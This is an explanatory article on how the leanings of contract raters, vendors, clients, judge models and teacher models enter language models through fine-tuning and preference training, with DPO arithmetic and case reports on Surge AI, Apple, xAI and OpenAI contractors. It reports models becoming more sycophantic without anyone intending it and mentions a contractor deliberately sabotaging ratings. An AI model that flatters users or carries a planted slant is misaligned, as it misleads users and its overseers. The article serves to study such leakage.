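# How the Preferences of Data Contractors and Feedback Providers Leak into Trained Models

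## How do people and other models shape a language model after pretraining?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting what comes next. Its developer first pretrains it on a vast collection of documents, then trains it further on sample answers, choices between answers, scores, and written comments. This later material comes from contract workers, ordinary users, and now often other language models. Some of their preferences end up in the finished model even though its developer never asked for them.

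Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, tested 102 models and found that a request to name a running shoe brand gets the answer Nike, while a request to recommend one gets Brooks. It is hard to see why every major AI company would want that. In three models whose training stages are public, the preference for brands like Brooks grew mainly during the training that teaches a model which of two answers is better, even though the data for that training hardly mentions brands.

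A *provider* is any person, firm or model that supplies training examples, ratings or comments. A *leaning* is a provider's consistent preference that the task did not require, such as favouring one brand or one political view. *Leakage* occurs when a provider's leaning appears in the trained model's behaviour and the developer did not ask for it.

### Pretraining and imitation

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained its Olmo 3 models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text more readily than it answers questions. Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, gives an example with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush, then continues with executive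 orders and stray calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute made by training that base model further, gives only the name and the dates of the two terms.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first step in shaping a model after pretraining. The provider supplies complete answers to sample requests, and training makes those answers more probable, token by token. People wrote the answers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early assistant model. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) reports that about 40 people, most of them English speakers, worked on InstructGPT's training data. Olmo 3's reasoning version learned from about 2.3 million examples, with answers written largely by other models. According to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), most of the answers on mathematics and code came from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and most of those on chat and safety came from DeepSeek R1.

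Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce every token of an answer, so it can't teach the reasoning without also teaching the writer's fondness for bullet points.

### Choices, rewards and DPO

Judging an answer is easier than writing one, so the next stage usually relies on comparisons. A rater, meaning a person who compares or scores model answers, sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. This produces a preference pair, with one answer marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes rating forms with five or eight grades between "A is much better" and "B is much better", but developers commonly keep only which answer the rater preferred. The chosen answer may be incorrect, since it only has to look better than the other one, and the pair doesn't record why the rater preferred it.

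To learn from such pairs, a developer needs some model of the rater. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer a hidden score, its reward, and assumes that the rater's choice depends only on the gap between two rewards:

P(A beats B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ),  where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two answers, r(x, A) is the reward for answering x with A, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%.

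A reward model is a network that learns these scores. Developers often start from the SFT model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train it until its scores make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The reward model then replaces the raters: it scores the language model's answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, the standard objective also penalises drift from a reference model, normally the SFT checkpoint (the copy of the model saved after SFT). Training maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities are from the reference model's. A larger β penalises drift more heavily.

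These stages take little compute compared with pretraining. Türkoğlu's figures for the largest InstructGPT model are 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT and 60 for reinforcement learning, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3, the model it was built on. Those 40 people therefore had considerable influence on the model through a small share of its training compute.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The objective with the drift penalty has an exact solution: the best model gives each answer its old probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Take logarithms, subtract the expression for B from the one for A, and the rescaling factor cancels, because it is the same for every answer to x. What remains is

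r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β × [ log( p(A) / p(B) ) − log( q(A) / q(B) ) ]

where p(A) and p(B) are the probabilities that the trained model assigns to the two answers given x, q(A) and q(B) are those that the reference model assigns, and β is the price of drift as before. The reward gap, in other words, is β times the change in the log-odds of A against B since the reference checkpoint. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts the right-hand side into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the language model on the pairs directly. Each step raises the chosen answer and lowers the rejected one, with most force where the model has the order wrong.

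The relation also shows how a mild leaning among raters can affect a model. Suppose raters, faced with two equally good answers, pick the one that praises a certain brand 60% of the time. The reward gap is then log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If β is 0.1, the log-odds shift by about 4.1, which multiplies the odds by 58, so a model that started at even odds ends up praising the brand more than 98% of the time. If β is 1, the same model ends up at 60%, like the raters. These figures are for the exact optimum, and real training usually stops short of it. Ettinger and colleagues went through their pairs only once and found that stopping early was important. Still, the model's preference can end up stronger than the raters' 60/40. Raters who choose at random produce no reward gap on average and so don't shift the model either way, which is why the definition of a leaning requires consistency.

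Olmo 3 shows how much the contrast within a preference pair matters. Its developers found that further imitation of Alibaba's Qwen3 32B made their reasoning model worse, but the model improved when they paired the same kind of answers, as chosen, with answers from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, as rejected. So training picks up whatever regularly separates chosen answers from rejected ones, and a large model's answers surely differ from a small one's in more than the quality of their reasoning. The non-reasoning version of Olmo 3 learned from 125,000 pairs of this sort, along with others in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 selected the chosen and rejected answers from those of 23 models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that sycophantic agreement, the habit of going along with the user, more than doubled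 in the 7-billion-parameter model at this stage, though nobody had intended it.

### Judges, comments and teachers

GPT-4.1 acted there as a judge model, a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a human rater. Judge models are attractive mostly because they cost less. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert estimates that one preference costs between one and ten dollars, or more, from a human and less than a cent from a model.

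Reinforcement learning can also use a model as a judge. In that stage of Olmo 3's training, programs check answers on mathematics and code, while Qwen3 32B scores open-ended chat responses between 0 and 1. The model in training writes several answers to each prompt, and the update favours those that score above the group's average. Ettinger and colleagues report that removing the drift penalty at this stage did not cause over-optimisation, but without it, no term in the objective pulls the model back towards its starting point.

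The judge works from a written instruction, and such instructions leave a lot open. An influential one, reprinted in the RLHF Book, lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but leaves the judge to decide how to weigh creativity against accuracy. Lambert quotes a rule of thumb from early debates on the subject: human data is noisy but has little bias, while model-made data is the opposite. The rule makes sense under the Bradley-Terry arithmetic, because the different tastes of forty raters partly cancel out, whereas a single judge applies the same taste to every pair. But the rule somewhat understates human bias, because raters share some leanings that don't cancel out, such as a preference for long answers and for answers that agree with their own opinions.

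Textual feedback consists of written comments on a model's answers, which the developer uses for training. Unlike scores and choices, it includes the reasons for a judgment. Users will not supply a critique with every question, so the model has to learn from the comments beforehand. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this. In the first, the model answers a prompt, reads a critique and writes a revised answer. Training then makes successful revisions more likely in response to the original prompt alone. In the second, the model also learns to predict the critique, and so learns to imitate the critic.

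In distillation, which relies most on other models, a student model learns from training data that a teacher model generates. The simplest form is SFT on machine-written answers, as with QwQ-32B and Olmo 3. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher grades each token. The grade is the log of the probability the teacher gives that token minus the log of the probability the student gives it, so training makes a token more likely when the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does. The method generally requires both models to split text into the same tokens, so it works best within a single company's model family. Some students have acquired a teacher's trait from data that does not mention the trait, an effect that researchers call subliminal learning.

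### How much each channel can carry

A provider who writes a document can put far more information into one training example than a provider who ticks a box. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calculates the maximum for each in bits, where one bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question. The last row below extends the paper's calculation to an answer of 32,000 tokens, about the maximum length of the answers QwQ-32B regenerated for Olmo 3.

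| What the provider supplies | Most it can carry per example |
|---|---|
| A choice between two answers, or a mark of right or wrong | 1 bit |
| A score from 1 to 10 | 3.3 bits |
| A reward model's score, stored as a 16-bit number | 16 bits |
| A comment of 1,024 tokens | about 17,600 bits |
| A teacher's answer of 32,000 tokens | about 550,000 bits |

Ye and colleagues stress that these are upper bounds, because language is repetitive and a comment contains far less usable information than its length would permit. Their experiments suggest that the extra capacity still helps. When the commenting model could only pick one of ten stock pieces of advice (3.3 bits), a small student model's score on their test of answer quality rose from 64.8 to 66.3. With advice in full sentences, it reached 68.6. But ordinary reinforcement learning on a score from 1 to 10, also 3.3 bits, reached 67.7, so capacity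 alone does not determine how much a model learns.

Feedback that carries little information per item can still pass on a rater's leanings. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, but that is enough to express a preference for the longer answer, and a set of 200,000 pairs can repeat that preference 200,000 times. The amount of information per item matters more for how many separate leanings raters can pass on and how specific those leanings can be. A rater can recommend Brooks by name in a comment, but can do so by choosing between two answers only if one of them already recommends Brooks.

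The one-bit figure also assumes that the provider only chooses between answers. In Olmo 3's pairs of large-model and small-model answers, the large model's answer always wins, so the choice carries no information. Everything the provider contributes comes through the two texts, which can carry as much information as teacher data.

### Orders, inheritance and leakage

Developers instil some of a model's preferences deliberately. Olmo 3's SFT data includes 290 prompts about the model's own identity, so its developers intended it to introduce itself as Olmo. They also removed answers that mentioned other AI developers and answers whose reasoning reflected "Chinese political values". This looks like a defence against leakage from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, which both come from Chinese companies.

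It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a developer intended a model's preference. When Parikh asked models to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers, and other companies' models recommended it in 15%. Anthropic may have trained its models to favor Claude, or the preference may be a by-product of teaching them their name, and the percentages fit both explanations.

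Tendencies from pretraining can also be mistaken for leakage. Parikh found that base models already tend towards the recommended brand when a sentence reads like advice, before any rater or judge is involved. That tendency comes from web authors. Leakage here means what a later provider adds, which can be seen by comparing checkpoints from before and after training on the provider's data. If a stage of training strengthens a tendency the base model already had, this counts as leakage only if the provider's own leaning caused the change. The cause can be hard to identify, because a general push towards confident, advice-like answers might produce the same result.

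Comparing checkpoints can show when a preference changed, but not which provider caused the change. For the brands, Parikh only suspects the judge models. There is a little more evidence for sycophantic agreement. Blank and colleagues trained separately on the two kinds of Olmo 3 pairs, and the pairs judged by GPT-4.1 produced a lower rate of it than those that set a large model's response against a small model's. A better test would be to swap one provider for another, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the preference changes. Anyone with enough computing power can try this with model providers. It is harder with human raters because, according to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

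## What do data contractors bring into the training data?

Developers often hire vendors such as Surge AI, Mercor or TransPerfect, which recruit workers to write and rate training data. A preference in that data can come from the worker's own taste, the vendor's house rules, the developer's guidelines, or the worker's tools, which may include another chatbot.

These sources are hard to tell apart afterwards. Suppose a worker prefers the more cautious of two answers about vaccines. The worker may be cautious, the vendor may have barred the website that the bolder answer relies on, the client may have listed vaccines as a sensitive topic, or the worker may have asked a chatbot to choose. The preference pair looks the same in every case. Comments and written answers reveal a little more about the source, as these invented examples show.

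| Source of the leaning | In a rating | In a comment | In a written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's taste | Picks the friendlier of two correct answers | "This sounds cold" | Writes in a chatty style |
| Vendor's house rules | Marks down an answer that cites a barred website | "Use a better source" | Takes facts only from permitted websites |
| Client's guidelines | Marks down a short answer on a sensitive topic | "Add context and evidence" | Covers several points of view at length |
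| Worker's tools | Copies a chatbot's choice | Pastes a chatbot's critique | Submits a chatbot's text |

Whether a leaning counts as leakage depends on its source. For example, a model's caution about vaccines is leakage if it came from the vendor, but not if the client's guidelines called for it, because then the model is doing what its developer wanted. The models in these two cases might behave identically.

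### The worker's taste

OpenAI's review of ChatGPT conversations leaves much to each contractor's judgment. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who read real users' prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation. They summarise what the user seems to want, then rate and critique several of ChatGPT's answers. One instruction guide asks for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

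Before rating any answers, a contractor has to judge what the user wants. A user who complains that a manager keeps moving deadlines might want a plan, a draft email or some sympathy. A contractor who decides the user wants sympathy will probably mark down an answer that offers a plan. People also differ about how much warmth is appropriate, so two careful contractors could follow the guide and still rank the same answers in opposite orders.

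OpenAI steers these ratings on some points. According to internal documents that Cox saw, contractors are supposed to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and stop it from presenting itself as a person. OpenAI wants these changes, so they don't count as leakage. But contractors still have to judge when a kind response becomes flattery.

### The vendor's house rules

In July 2025 Business Insider obtained a spreadsheet listing the websites that Surge AI's workers could and could not use while fine-tuning Anthropic's models (summarised in Price, 2025, *Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic's AI*). The list permitted more than 120 sites, including Bloomberg, the New England Journal of Medicine and ten American universities, and barred The New York Times and Reddit. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, the spreadsheet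 was in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider pointed this out.

A list like this can shape an answer even if the worker has no view on the subject. A worker who uses a medical journal to write about a heart drug will probably report trial results in a formal tone, while one who starts from a Reddit thread may describe what it's like to take the drug. A model that imitates enough of the formal answers could learn to treat large American institutions as the normal place to look things up.

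Anthropic said that it had not known about the spreadsheet and that Surge AI had created it. Surge AI declined to comment on that point. If Anthropic is right, any resulting preference for the permitted sites would be leakage, whereas the same preference would be intended if Anthropic had requested the list. The list's purpose is unclear, though avoiding copyright trouble would be an obvious one. Price notes, however, that many of the permitted sites also restrict the use of their content. The Mayo Clinic, Cornell and Morningstar told Business Insider that they had no agreement with Anthropic to let it train on their content.

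Averaging scores across workers is more likely to cancel out their personal tastes than a contractor's house rules. Suppose 40 workers differ in how much they like answers that cite journals, with a standard deviation of 1 on the reward scale of the Bradley-Terry model. If their tastes are independent and centred on zero, the group's average will typically be about 1/√40, or 0.16, away from zero. A house rule that adds 0.4 to every worker's score for such answers also adds 0.4 to the average, enough for a preference of about 60/40. Hiring more workers reduces the effect of personal tastes on the average but not the effect of the house rule.

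Surge AI has also had its own safety guidelines for chatbots, which Inc magazine reported on and Futurism describes. Under the guidelines, a chatbot should decline to explain how to break into an office building but may discuss in general terms how people avoid security. Surge told Inc that the document was several years old and "purely for our internal research". That may well be true, and nothing in the report connects the document to a particular client's model. But the guidelines show that a vendor can have detailed opinions on questions a client might assume it had settled itself.

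### The client's guidelines

Apple's case concerns instructions from the client. In September 2025, Politico compared two versions of the guidelines that about 200 workers used at TransPerfect's Barcelona office, one from 2024 and one that Apple issued in March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*, the March version dropped sections on intolerance and systemic racism. It also expanded a list of sensitive topics, which already included gun control and LGBTQ+ rights, to cover diversity policies, Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir, Taiwan, vaccines and elections.

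According to AppleInsider, which thinks Politico greatly overstated the importance of the changes, such a label means that workers must pay close attention to the model's response, which needs more consideration, context and evidence than usual. Workers might therefore have rated a brief, correct answer about vaccines above a long, hedged one in February, but below it in April.

Both versions of the guidelines discuss the prompt "Hey, can you tell me why Trump supporters are so radical?", as quoted in MobileSyrup's *How Apple has trained its AI to respond to Trump's nonsense* (2025). The old guidelines treated the question as potentially "an example of discrimination based on political affiliation". The new ones tell workers to scrutinise the word "radical", which might seem inflammatory, and warn against stereotyping a whole group. Under either version, a worker would probably mark down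 an answer that agreed with the question, but the new wording gives a more specific reason to favour an answer that challenges the word "radical". That preference could spread to questions about other groups, since models often generalise, but this is a guess about training, not something Politico observed.

The new guidelines also reportedly contained a category called "Apple Brand Impacts". According to Particle News, a news aggregator, this category told workers to treat prompts about Apple, its executives and its reputation as sensitive. iThinkDifferent's *How Trump's return is reshaping Apple AI guidelines ahead of 2026 launch* says workers rated answers partly on how well each one protected Apple's brand. But AppleInsider says only that Apple asked workers to flag content that might disparage its executives, and sees nothing unusual in this.

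Scoring and flagging affect training differently. If protecting the brand raises an answer's score, the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that favour Apple. A flag might only send the answer to someone else for review, or remove it from the data. Removing every critical answer would also bias the data in Apple's favour, but removing only false accusations might not.

Apple said that claims of a shift in its approach or policy were "completely false", and that it regularly updates the topics it uses. TransPerfect also denied the report, saying it had received more than 70 updates to its guidelines over the past year, none of which changed any policy. Neither company denied the specific changes in wording. 9to5Mac points this out about Apple, and Politico noted that TransPerfect's statement did not specify which claims it was denying. The dispute is largely about whether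 these edits amount to a new policy, but they affect training either way, because workers apply the wording they are given. At more than one update a week, a year of ratings would also mix many versions of the rules.

According to its statement, Apple trains its own models and uses vendors to evaluate them. Ratings used only for evaluation can't push a model towards an answer as a reward model does, though they can influence which version the company releases. 9to5Mac notes that researchers can also use such feedback to retrain models, but public accounts don't establish how Apple used these ratings.

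xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, gave its workers more openly political instructions. In February 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI had told its "AI tutors" to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". CBS News adds that the onboarding documents told them Grok should not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias. It should also avoid claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. According to Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, reviewers had instructions to challenge Grok's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has described its aim as "an absolute focus on truth, whether politically correct or not".

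Even if that aim is sincere and every correction a tutor makes is accurate, uneven checking can produce a slant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Grok starts with 100 errors that favour the left and 100 that favour the right. If tutors correct 80 of the first group but only 20 of the second, the remaining errors favour the right by four to one. The reverse would happen at a company whose reviewers looked mainly for errors that favour the right.

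A model that avoids what xAI calls woke ideology behaves as its developer intended, so most of this would not be leakage. But people disagree about what the phrase covers. One tutor might object to any mention of systemic racism, while another might object only to an answer that refuses to discuss the evidence. If the guidelines don't cover such cases, tutors will decide them according to their own politics.

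### The tools workers use

When a contractor asks a chatbot for help, the chatbot's preferences enter the training data, even though neither the vendor nor the client chose it as a feedback provider. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reported that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor said that people use AI "all the time" and that the companies regularly dismiss them for it. Another admitted using it and showed a termination letter that mentioned the "authenticity" of the work. According to an internal document, some of these projects involve more than ten thousand contractors.

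Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company replied that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. But it can remove only the people it catches, and removing them does not by itself remove the work they have already delivered.

It's easy to see why workers use chatbots. The dismissed contractor told Cox about needing "a little boost" in a job that brought no joy. In *This is Capitalism* (2026), Luciana draws on experience at an outsourcing firm that serves Apple in Spain to describe monotony and intense pressure to meet impossible productivity targets. The piece is not about AI use, but such conditions surely make a chatbot tempting.

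Contractors who submit AI-written text are difficult to catch. A document for reviewers, the contractors who check other contractors' work, forbids AI detection tools because they are unreliable. It also bars reviewers from using AI themselves, including Grammarly and AI translation. Reviewers instead look for repetitive words, heavy use of the em dash and suspiciously fast work, and they must not tell workers what made them suspicious. These checks probably catch careless workers. They also give honest workers who like em dashes a reason to avoid them, so the search for AI text may itself slightly bias the training data.

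Academic researchers have much the same problem. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk et al., 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers written by a language model. Among people with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed them, which suggests that some of the others had missed them. Most of the 44 relied on an AI-like style or unusually fast work, and only five used detection software. When they found such answers, 57% excluded them, but 14% kept at least some without special treatment.

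These surveys cover academic projects, where the stakes and checks differ from those at OpenAI. Still, Velutharambath and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that 34% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment platform, admitted using language models for open-ended questions. They conclude that it is not yet feasible to reliably separate human answers from AI-assisted ones. This is partly because a worker may write a draft and have a chatbot polish it, or edit a chatbot's draft. Even light editing by a language model can change a text's meaning and voice. Text labeled "human data" may therefore not have been written entirely by the person the vendor paid. Any chatbot involved may come from a rival developer and have leanings of its own.

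Language models can influence contractors' ratings as well as their prose. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 people made more than 7,000 judgments on subjective labelling tasks, some of them with a language model's suggestion. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster, and moved their labels strongly towards the model's. Models also scored much better against these assisted labels than against labels from unassisted people. So when a developer checks a judge model against assisted ratings, some of the agreement may come from the model's own influence on the raters.

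The researchers chose which suggestions participants saw, whereas a contractor who breaks the rules chooses when to ask a chatbot and whether to follow its answer. Still, a simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. If 34% of raters copied a chatbot that always picks answer A, and the rest split evenly, A would win 67% of the comparisons (0.34 + 0.66 × 0.5 = 0.67). With a small β, the trained model's preference could be even stronger. Nobody has shown that a third of the raters at any major developer behave this way, and a real chatbot's choices would be less uniform.

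A supplier could also steer a model on purpose, and one contractor told Cox about sometimes choosing the worst answers as sabotage.

### Has anyone measured the effect on a model?

The reports about Surge AI, Apple and xAI describe instructions, and those about OpenAI's contractors describe how the contractors worked. None of them compares a model before and after training on that work. In Apple's case, the workers were reportedly rating an unreleased chatbot, so outsiders had no finished product to test.

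There is more to examine in Grok's case, but its changes have several possible causes. In July 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported complaints that followed a change to Grok's internal instructions, which now told it to assume that media viewpoints are biased. A developer can add such instructions to every conversation and change the model's behaviour overnight, without any new ratings. The complaints are therefore weak evidence of what the tutors had taught Grok.

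*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares 250 conversations about abortion held with Grok 3 in February 2026 to another 250 held with Grok 4.3 in July, using the same script and the same five political identities for the user. When the user appeared strongly liberal, the average score of the answers that took a position fell from 9.24 to 4.41 on the study's stance scale. For moderately liberal users the average was 5.05 both times, but the share of responses that took a position fell from 29% to 15%.

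The 9.24 figure is based on only 34 responses, 28 of them from the third turn of the conversation, so it mostly reflects what Grok 3 said after the user persisted. Grok 4.3 answered about as often at the start as at the end. GPT-5.5 judged both sets, which keeps the standard constant. But the February conversations came from an archive and included no version without a political identity, so they can't show how Grok 3 answered users who didn't reveal one.

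The difference for strongly liberal users is large enough to take seriously, but the comparison doesn't show what caused it, because a new release can differ from an old one in its pretraining, SFT data, ratings and instructions. To isolate the effect of the guidelines, a developer could have similar groups of workers rate the same answers under the old and new guidelines, train a copy of the same checkpoint on each set of ratings, and ask both copies the same questions. A third group with no political guidelines would help show how much the workers' own preferences contributed.

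## Do raters' political and social leanings reach the model?

Unlike the reports on contractors' political guidelines, experiments can measure how raters' politics affect a model. Researchers have collected or simulated feedback from groups with different views, trained a copy of the same model on each group's feedback, and compared the copies. The copies differed by a few percentage points with real raters and by much more with simulated partisans.

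### How a shared leaning survives averaging

Personal tastes largely cancel out when they centre on zero, as in the example of the 40 workers. Political tastes need not centre on zero, because the people who sign up for rating work may lean one way as a group. One extra term in the Bradley-Terry model can represent this. Suppose some answers have a feature, such as praise for free markets, that makes them neither better nor worse. The probability that rater i picks A over B is then

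P(i picks A) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) + bᵢ × [ f(A) − f(B) ] )

Here r is the part of the reward that all raters agree on, and f is 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Rater i's leaning is bᵢ, which is positive if the rater likes the feature and negative if they dislike it. The new term is zero if both answers praise free markets or if neither does.

Now take two equally good answers, of which only A has the feature. Suppose 70% of raters have a leaning of +1 and 30% have a leaning of −1. Those who like the feature pick A 73.1% of the time, and those who dislike it pick A 26.9% of the time. The share of labels that favour A is

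0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.269 = 0.592

The training data normally doesn't record who gave which label, so a reward model fits a single reward gap of log(0.592/0.408), or 0.37, to all of them. Praise for free markets therefore counts as a small sign of quality. At the DPO optimum with β = 0.1, the log-odds of such praise shift by 3.7, which multiplies the odds by about 42. A model that started at even odds ends up praising free markets 98% of the time, although three in ten raters dislike it.

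Collecting more labels doesn't remove the leaning. With 100 comparisons, chance typically moves the share by about five points, so a developer could easily miss a leaning of this size. With 10,000, chance moves it by only half a point, and the reward model learns the leaning more accurately.

A majority vote amplifies the preference for A. If three randomly chosen raters judge each pair and the developer keeps only the winner, A wins 64% of the time. The reward gap rises to 0.56, and the factor at the optimum rises from 42 to about 280.

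Opposed leanings of equal size cancel. If half the raters lean +1 and half lean −1, 50% of the labels favour the feature, because σ(1) and σ(−1) add up to 1. But a small group with strong feelings may not balance a large group with mild ones, since each rater gets one vote per comparison however much they care. If 30% lean +3 and 70% lean −1, the average leaning is +0.2, yet only 47% of the labels favour the feature, so the model learns to avoid it slightly.

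### Why training usually stops short of the optimum

The factor of 42 describes where DPO would end up if it ran to completion. Let m be the change so far in the log-odds of A against B. Averaged over the labels in this example, each pair pushes m upwards by an amount proportional to

β × ( 0.592 − σ(βm) )

At the start of training, m is zero and σ(βm) is 0.5, so the push is 0.092β. If raters preferred a feature every time, the push would be 0.5β, more than five times as large. The push weakens as m grows and reaches zero when m is 3.7, but a training run that goes through its pairs once, in small steps, can end long before m gets that high.

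The optimum also depends on the assumption that training can set the probability of every answer separately. In practice, an update that favours one answer also affects many others, and the pairs differ in length, accuracy and tone as well as in politics. Researchers often restrict training further by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Both experiments on group feedback described below used LoRA.

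### Feedback from real groups of people

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. A model without safety filtering wrote the answers, and it was sometimes told to respond as a Republican voter or as an empathetic person. Each participant rated five answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities.

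The researchers tried to balance the participants' politics, but 54% described themselves as liberal or rather liberal and 19% as conservative or rather conservative. A developer who recruits raters online without trying to balance their politics could easily end up with a 70/30 split.

The groups rated differently. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving an answer a higher toxicity rating. For emotional awareness, conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants.

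Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train copies of seven models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from each group. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the copies' answers. The table gives the average differences across the seven models.

| Copies compared | Quality rated and tested | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative raters | Emotional awareness (0 or 1) | +0.049 |
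| White minus Black raters | Emotional awareness (0 or 1) | +0.046 |
| Female minus male raters | Toxicity (0 to 1) | −0.035 |

All three differences are statistically significant. The judge marked each answer as emotionally aware or not, so 0.049 means about five more emotionally aware answers in a hundred. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between female and male raters. But training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness raised that score by only 0.083, so the difference between liberal and conservative raters was more than half as large as the gain from training.

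Conservatives gave higher marks for emotional awareness, yet the copies trained on liberals' ratings scored higher, which is a little puzzling. Generosity alone can't explain this, because a point that a rater adds to every answer cancels out when the rater compares two of them. The groups may have ranked the answers differently, or some generosity may have affected the comparisons when the researchers turned separate scores into pairs. GPT-4o-mini may also score emotional awareness more as liberals do. Two human experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time on 50 answers, but that doesn't show whether conservative raters would have agreed.

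Liberals differed from conservatives on average, but raters within each group also disagreed a lot, which probably kept the effects small. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for every group.

The groups' ratings led to differences only in the quality that the raters had judged. Copies trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ in emotional awareness from copies trained on men's, and copies trained on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness did not differ in toxicity from copies trained on conservatives'. The two qualities are still related, since training on everyone's toxicity ratings also raised emotional awareness by 0.068, almost as much as training on emotional awareness itself. The researchers didn't ask the models about taxes or immigration, so the experiment can't show whether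 training on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness would shift a model's views on either.

How the researchers combined the ratings also mattered. Keeping every individual rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for keeping only the majority's rating and 0.039 for keeping only unanimous ratings. Keeping every rating may have helped partly because it produced more training pairs, but averaging the ratings for each answer lowered toxicity almost as much, by 0.229. The researchers didn't test whether a majority vote also strengthens a group's leaning, as one would expect from the arithmetic.

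### Feedback from simulated partisans

In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) simulated their groups, which made them far more uniform. They took 500 questions with wide partisan gaps from OpinionQA, a dataset built from Pew Research Center surveys. The model wrote eight answers to each question. A simulated Democrat marked the answer most popular with real Democrats as chosen and the least popular as rejected, and a simulated Republican did the same based on popularity with real Republicans.

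One copy of each model learned from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other learned from the reverse. Both copies trained on the same questions and candidate answers, with 50 simulated users per question and β set to 0.1. The researchers repeated the procedure five times for each of three models and tested the copies on 160 new questions with wide partisan gaps.

The simplest measure, choice divergence, is the share of questions on which the two copies pick different answers. It averaged 41% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, 21% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral AI's Mistral-7B. The main experiment never trained two copies on the same audience, so some of this divergence could be random variation between training runs.

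The directional gap handles this problem better. An answer's score is the share of Democrats who gave it in the survey minus the share of Republicans who did. The directional gap is the average score of the answers the mostly Democratic copy picks minus the average for the mostly Republican copy. It was positive in all 15 runs, which random variation can't easily explain.

Törnberg's team also tried gentler training on two of the models, using a third of the learning rate and one pass through the data instead of two. Choice divergence was then only 3.1% for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral. The directional gap shrank less. Their figures for a matched comparison imply a gap of about 0.011 to 0.012 under gentle training and 0.024 to 0.045 under stronger training. So the few answers that changed under gentle training must have been strongly partisan, while stronger training also changed many answers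 that had less to do with party.

Even the stronger training was far from the theoretical optimum. On a two-option question where the parties disagree, 90% of the labels favour one answer, which gives a reward gap of log 9. At that optimum, with β at 0.1, the odds would shift by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, and the two copies would give opposite answers to nearly every such question in the training data. The comparison is rough, because the test questions were new and both parties may have had the same favourite answer on some of them, but it shows how much the outcome depends on when training stops.

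A smaller experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, run once per condition, varied the amount of feedback. As the number of simulated users per question rose from 10 to 20 to 50, choice divergence rose from 21% to 27% to 33%. The extra users repeated the same preferences on the same questions, which gave the model more updates in the same direction.

To test for cancellation in the same small model, the researchers replaced a growing share of each copy's audience with users drawn from the whole survey population.

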